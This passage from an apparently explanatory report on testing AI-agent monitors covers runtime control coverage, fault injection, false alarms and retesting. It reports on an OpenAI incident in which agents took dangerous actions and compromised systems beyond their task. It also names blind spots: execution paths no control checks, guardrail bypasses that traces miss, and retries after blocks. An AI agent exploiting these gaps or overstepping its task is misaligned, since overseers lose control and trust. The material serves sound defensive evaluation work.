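All these calculations assume that the monitor sees every interaction. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured how far this is true of current runtime controls. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as calling a remote tool, starting another program or opening a network connection directly. They also describe eight designs, ranging from no control to a control in the operating system's kernel.

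From the designs, they predict large differences in coverage. A simple gateway in front of remote tools is certain to check only one of the 15 paths, and the permission system inside an agent's harness checks five. A control in the kernel could check 13, though without knowing what each operation is for. Five paths escape every design outside the kernel, even when those designs are combined.

The researchers then tested real products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, agentgateway and ActPlane. Each test had three steps:

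1. Attempt an action that the control must refuse, and continue only if it refuses and logs the refusal.
2. Have the harness carry out 15 scripted actions, with no language model involved.
3. Compare the control's log with the record of an independent sensor in the kernel, and classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something else, such as a network block.

A harness's permission system combined with Microsoft's gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files and starting programs. ActPlane, which works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight. It missed one network message and all the tool calls because it had no sensor at those points. Together, the two approaches should check 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not run that combination.

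These counts don't estimate coverage in daily use, because real agents use some paths more often than others. The scripted actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis. "Checked" means only that the control examined an action, even if it then made the wrong decision. The framework assumes a single agent, so for a group, operators would also have to test whether the monitor connects one agent's write to a shared file with another agent's read.

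### Planted faults and rehearsed incidents

To measure detection, operators need known harmful cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading a sample of unflagged interactions, which is a reasonable way to find common misses but works badly for rare ones. In the example with a million interactions, the monitor misses one harmful interaction a day, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 random unflagged interactions has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

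Engineers can test monitoring by planting faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that chaos engineering does this in live systems to check that they tolerate realistic failures. In a group of agents, an engineer can delay a message, corrupt a tool's output or send a task to the wrong agent. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each planted fault in the same trace as the agents' normal work, so engineers know when and where it happened. Engineers must hide these marks from the monitor under test.

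Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted ten kinds of fault in five multi-agent applications. They recorded 250 faulty runs and 25 clean ones, and checked that each fault had occurred. Language models then tried to identify the faults from the traces. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right kind of fault in 24.8% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. This understates how useful an alarm could be, because an operator may not need to know exactly which kind of fault occurred to respond.

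The models almost never identified bypassed guardrails, where a safety check passes a request it should have blocked. The trace shows an ordinary "pass", so a monitor can detect the fault only by checking the request itself. Giving the models a clean run of the same task to compare against helped with some faults but not with this one. A monitor that relies on the results of other safeguards will have the same weakness.

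Measuring the false alarm rate requires a separate test on harmless cases, and it takes many cases to show that the rate is low. Gao calculates that even a 5% limit requires at least 59 independent cases. By the rule of three, the 0.1% limit in the earlier example would require about 3,000 cases with no false alarms.

A good score on planted faults is weak evidence about faults nobody foresaw, because engineers can plant only what they can imagine. They may also have designed the monitor with the same faults in mind. Pramod and colleagues similarly expect benchmark results to overestimate safety, because nobody can list every harmful intention in advance. The detector G-Safeguard, for example, did far worse on attacks that differed from those it was trained on. Operators can get a more realistic estimate by having a separate team plant kinds of fault that the monitor's designers have never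 seen, though the score still covers only faults that team thought of.

A rehearsed incident tests the staff as well as the monitor. For example, one test agent could leave a harmless note in a shared service and a second could reply, on a date kept from the on-call staff. The operator would record when the monitor raised an alarm, when somebody read it, what they decided and when the agents stopped. OpenAI is now adding automated probes and tripwires that regularly test its controls, though these alone don't show how staff would respond.

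### OpenAI's test in hindsight

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran auto-review, one of its production safeguards, on records of the agents involved. Auto-review has a second model examine tool calls that need special permissions before they run, and it blocks risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI had not used it in the evaluation. In preliminary experiments, it "would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout" (a rollout is one agent's run). OpenAI also says that the monitor it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

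Both results suggest that existing methods could recognise much of this behaviour, so the main failure was in coverage. OpenAI had concentrated this kind of monitoring on its internal coding agents rather than on research workloads, such as the evaluation in which the incident began.

The results are much weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would work in use. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, and a monitor could flag most dangerous actions just by flagging everything. OpenAI also already knew what had happened in the runs when it chose them. The records have gaps and some altered entries, and METR did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

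The main limitation of testing on recordings is that a recorded agent cannot react to the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues, who also tested their rules on recordings, leave open how agents adapt once a monitor starts to intervene. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of dangerous actions, and a blocked agent tries again in another way. If the outcomes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through. If the safeguard instead stops the agent permanently the first time it flags an action, it is much more effective. The recording is identical in both cases, so replaying it cannot show which would happen.

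A live trial would put new agents in an isolated copy of the system, give them some unsolvable tasks, and compare groups with and without the safeguard. OpenAI has done something closer to this for its production instructions and harness. In a new evaluation, these measures could reduce the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its usual level. This is better evidence than a replay because the models could choose new actions, but it tests prevention, not whether a monitor would catch the remaining cases.

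### When staff judge an alarm harmless

In the base-rate example, reviewers see about 111 false alarms for every true one. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time but catch nothing. If a monitor has a detection rate of 90% but staff recognise only half of the true alarms, the overall detection rate is 45%. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, for example, was correct but did not lead staff to stop the run.

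The wording of an alarm can help reviewers recognise problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises that each request to a person should state the outcome at stake, include a question that can be answered in one line, list the options and recommend one. The request must also arrive while the person can still change the outcome. Operators can test the alarms by mixing planted cases into the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers recognise.

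OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish that an alarm is false within 30 minutes of being notified. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. Pausing when staff are unsure, instead of letting the agents continue, is a sensible default. But even if staff meet both limits, agents could have an hour to act. At the rate of the first three hours on the main message board, they would post about 400 messages in that time.

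### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. OpenAI warns that several small, seemingly unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a security gap. Some changes call for a new test at once:

- A new model may behave differently under the same monitor. When Kekatos and colleagues applied one set of rules to recordings of 22 models, the detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%.
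- New tools change what normal work looks like. The same rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs in banking tasks, but only 16.5% and 11.1% in travel tasks.
- More agents produce more events. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per event and independent errors, ten agents that take 20 steps each have an 18% chance of causing at least one false alarm. For a hundred agents, the chance is 86%.

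Larger groups can also develop behaviour that smaller ones never showed, so operators should repeat the detection tests at the new size as well as adjusting the threshold.

Changes to the monitor matter just as much. A new version of the model that judges transcripts may apply the same instructions differently, and a moving baseline changes even when nobody touches the system. Routine maintenance can also disable a control. Toyoda and colleagues found that ActPlane failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel. Their first step, attempting an action that the control must refuse, would reveal such a failure immediately and is easy enough to repeat before every run.
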